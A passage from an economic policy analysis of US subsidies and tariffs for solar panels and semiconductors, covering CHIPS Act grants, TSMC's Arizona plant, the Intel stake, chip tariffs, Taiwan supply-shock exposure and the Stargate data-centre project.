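Some of those panels would have been made without the credit. If the 7 gigawatts of older factories would have kept running at full output without it, the credit added about 23 gigawatts, at a cost of 9 cents per extra watt instead of 7. The true cost per extra watt could be higher, because tariffs alone might have led some of the new factories to open.

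Higher module prices raise the total cost of solar power only slightly. A large solar farm with sun-tracking panels costs about $1.06 per watt to build, so a seven-cent increase adds less than 7%. SEIA doesn't expect the new duties to change installations much in the near term, because developers bought a lot of equipment before the duties began. Installations recovered to 11.4 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier. SEIA still forecasts flat installations until 2031, which it blames on slow permits, grid connection delays and the loss of tax credits.

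The United States should be nearly self-sufficient in solar modules by 2030, according to the IEA, but it is much further from self-sufficiency in cells and wafers. If the new plants open on time, China will lose much of its leverage over American solar. However, assembling panels from imported cells mostly replaces dependence on imported panels with dependence on imported cells.

### Chips

The CHIPS and Science Act, also from August 2022, set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories and created a 25% tax credit for building them. The 2025 law raised the credit to 35%. The act's supporters wanted to reverse a long decline in the American share of the world's chip fabrication capacity, which was 37% in 1990 and 10% in 2024, according to the White House proclamation. For the most complex logic chips, the American share was zero in 2022 and Taiwan's was 92% (ITIF, 2025).

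The Biden administration finalised the largest awards in its last months:

| Company | Grant ($ billion) |
|---|---:|
| Intel | 7.9 |
| TSMC | 6.6 |
| Micron | 6.2 |
| Samsung | 4.7 |

#### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona factory began volume production on a four-nanometre process at the end of 2024. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell AI chips made there. The wafer still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, so an interruption in Taiwan would have stopped production of those chips too. An American factory adds much less security until the packaging is also done outside Taiwan. The chips also need memory, which comes mainly from South Korea.

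The CHIPS Act subsidy was not the only reason TSMC invested in Arizona. The company announced its first factory there in May 2020, more than two years before the act, with a budget of $12 billion. It was counting on government support, but Congress had not yet passed any. The plan grew to $40 billion in December 2022 and to $65 billion in 2024, when TSMC got its preliminary award. In March 2025 it grew to $165 billion without any new grant.

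The $6.6 billion grant is about 10% of the $65 billion plan and 4% of the $165 billion one. The 25% tax credit is worth more, about $16 billion on the $65 billion plan if all the spending qualifies. But TSMC added the last $100 billion after threats of chip tariffs and a surge in American orders for AI chips, so it is hard to say how much of it the subsidies caused. The act probably mattered most between 2022 and 2024, when TSMC more than quintupled its original plan.

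Oxford Economics found in 2024 that the United States had limited the growth of its exposure to a Taiwan crisis since 2019, partly by encouraging chipmakers to build at home under the CHIPS Act and by buying less from China. The subsidised factories had made hardly any advanced chips by then, so buying less from China more likely explains any change.

#### The stake in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's subsidy into a stake of about 10% in the company. The government took 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion was CHIPS Act money that Intel had been awarded but not received, and the other $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military.

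Taxpayers got shares in Intel for money the government had already promised to give the company, so the shares are not an extra investment in American factories. Each $10 change in Intel's share price changes the value of the government's stake by about $4.3 billion. The government took no board seat. It also gave up its rights to reclaim earlier grants and to share in the profits from the projects those grants paid for, so it had less control over what Intel built.

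China's Big Fund also buys shares in chipmakers, but it was set up to do so and invests across the industry. Intel's main difficulty has been finding outside customers for its most advanced factories, and having the government as a shareholder solves that only if the government can persuade American chip designers to place orders.

#### Chip tariffs and the Taiwan deal

In January 2026 Trump used the same national security law to put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips. The tariff exempted chips for American data centres, so it fell mainly on chips that pass through the United States to other countries, such as Nvidia's H200s for China. It gave the government a way to collect its quarter of those sales, but did little to encourage anyone to make chips in America.

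A day later the administration announced a deal with Taiwan. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. In return the United States promised lower tariffs, and companies that build American chip factories could import a limited number of chips duty-free. Like the solar exemptions, the deal uses the threat of a tariff to get factories built. The companies' investment is still a promise and may include projects that TSMC had already announced.

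A broad tariff would be much more costly. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) models tariffs on all imported chips:

| Tariff | GDP growth lost, year 1 | GDP growth lost, year 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| 50% | 0.40% | 1.94% |

The tariff in the second row is five times as high as in the first, but the loss after ten years is more than 11 times as large. At 25%, the average American would lose $170 in the first year and a total of $4,825 over ten years. Chips go into so many other products that a tax on them also raises costs for American manufacturers and data centres.

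A 25% tariff on imported chips and servers would immediately raise AI companies' costs. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. If half of that went on imported chips and servers, the tariff would cost them about $87 billion a year, more than twice the CHIPS Act's budget for grants.

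### Exposure to a Taiwan shock

Supply security is the main argument for paying more to make chips at home. A war, a blockade or an earthquake in Taiwan could cut off most of the world's advanced chips. A 2023 US International Trade Commission working paper, cited by ITIF, estimated that a major disruption would raise US logic chip prices by 59%.

China would suffer more. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through *input–output tables*, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Suppose a carmaker spends 2% of its revenue on chips and 20% on electronic parts, and the makers of those parts spend 30% of their revenue on chips:

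2% + (20% × 30%) = 8%

The carmaker depends on chips four times as much as its own purchases suggest. The parts makers have suppliers too, and so do those suppliers. If A is the table of what each industry buys from the others per dollar of output, the standard way to add up every step is:

total requirements = A + A² + A³ + …

Epoch AI used the tables to model a Taiwan shock and trade decoupling. China is more exposed, probably because its electronics factories build foreign chips into phones and computers for the rest of the world.

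Bloomberg Economics (2026) also estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would reduce China's GDP by more than America's, 11% compared with 6.6%, a ratio of about 1.7. These figures include the war's other economic damage as well as the loss of chips. The world would lose $10.6 trillion in the first year.

Both estimates cover whole economies, and a country that is less exposed overall could still have more to lose in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that America's ability to lead in AI depends on Taiwan's supply chain. Nvidia gets its most advanced chips from Taiwan's TSMC, while China's SMIC now makes chips for Huawei.

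The world's AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so if American supply stopped for a year, the United States would end that year with about 30% of the compute it would otherwise have had. It would still be ahead of China. If the United States stayed at 14.4 million H100e while China added the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, the American lead would fall from about 7:1 to 5:1. At that rate, China would need about 13 more years to catch up, or fewer if Huawei's output grew, which would take more memory.

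AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) recommends a wider range of suppliers, approved backups, mineral reserves and investment in selected factories, rather than trying to make every part of a chip in the United States, which it considers unrealistic. American chipmakers get more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026), so a factory in Arizona can still stop for lack of a Chinese input. A reserve of the scarcest materials would cost far less than another factory and could be ready much sooner.

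### Stargate and other private projects

The best-known American AI project, Stargate, is a private venture. Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025, alongside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The companies said they would spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion. The announcement included no federal money, but Trump offered to use emergency powers to help the project get electricity.

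The government has mostly contributed permission and publicity. This can be valuable when a grid connection takes years, but its dollar value is hard to estimate. Exempting data centres from the chip tariff is worth more in dollars, though it only spares companies a cost the government itself would have imposed.

Stargate's $500 billion was planned spending, so the amount built is a better measure of progress. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 megawatts of IT power in November 2026. At Colossus 2's cost of about $38 million per megawatt, that capacity would cost about $31 billion, or 6% of the plan. Other sites are under construction, so Stargate's overall progress is greater.

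Public money is small beside private spending on AI. The CHIPS Act's $39 billion in grants, spread over several years, equals less than 6% of what the five companies in CNAS's count plan to spend in 2026 alone. Those companies would have built most of their data centres without these policies, because they expect the data centres to make money. It is less clear that chip factories would have been built in the United States without them. TSMC could serve the same customers from Taiwan, and no single customer has much reason to pay extra for American-made chips as insurance when that would also protect its competitors.
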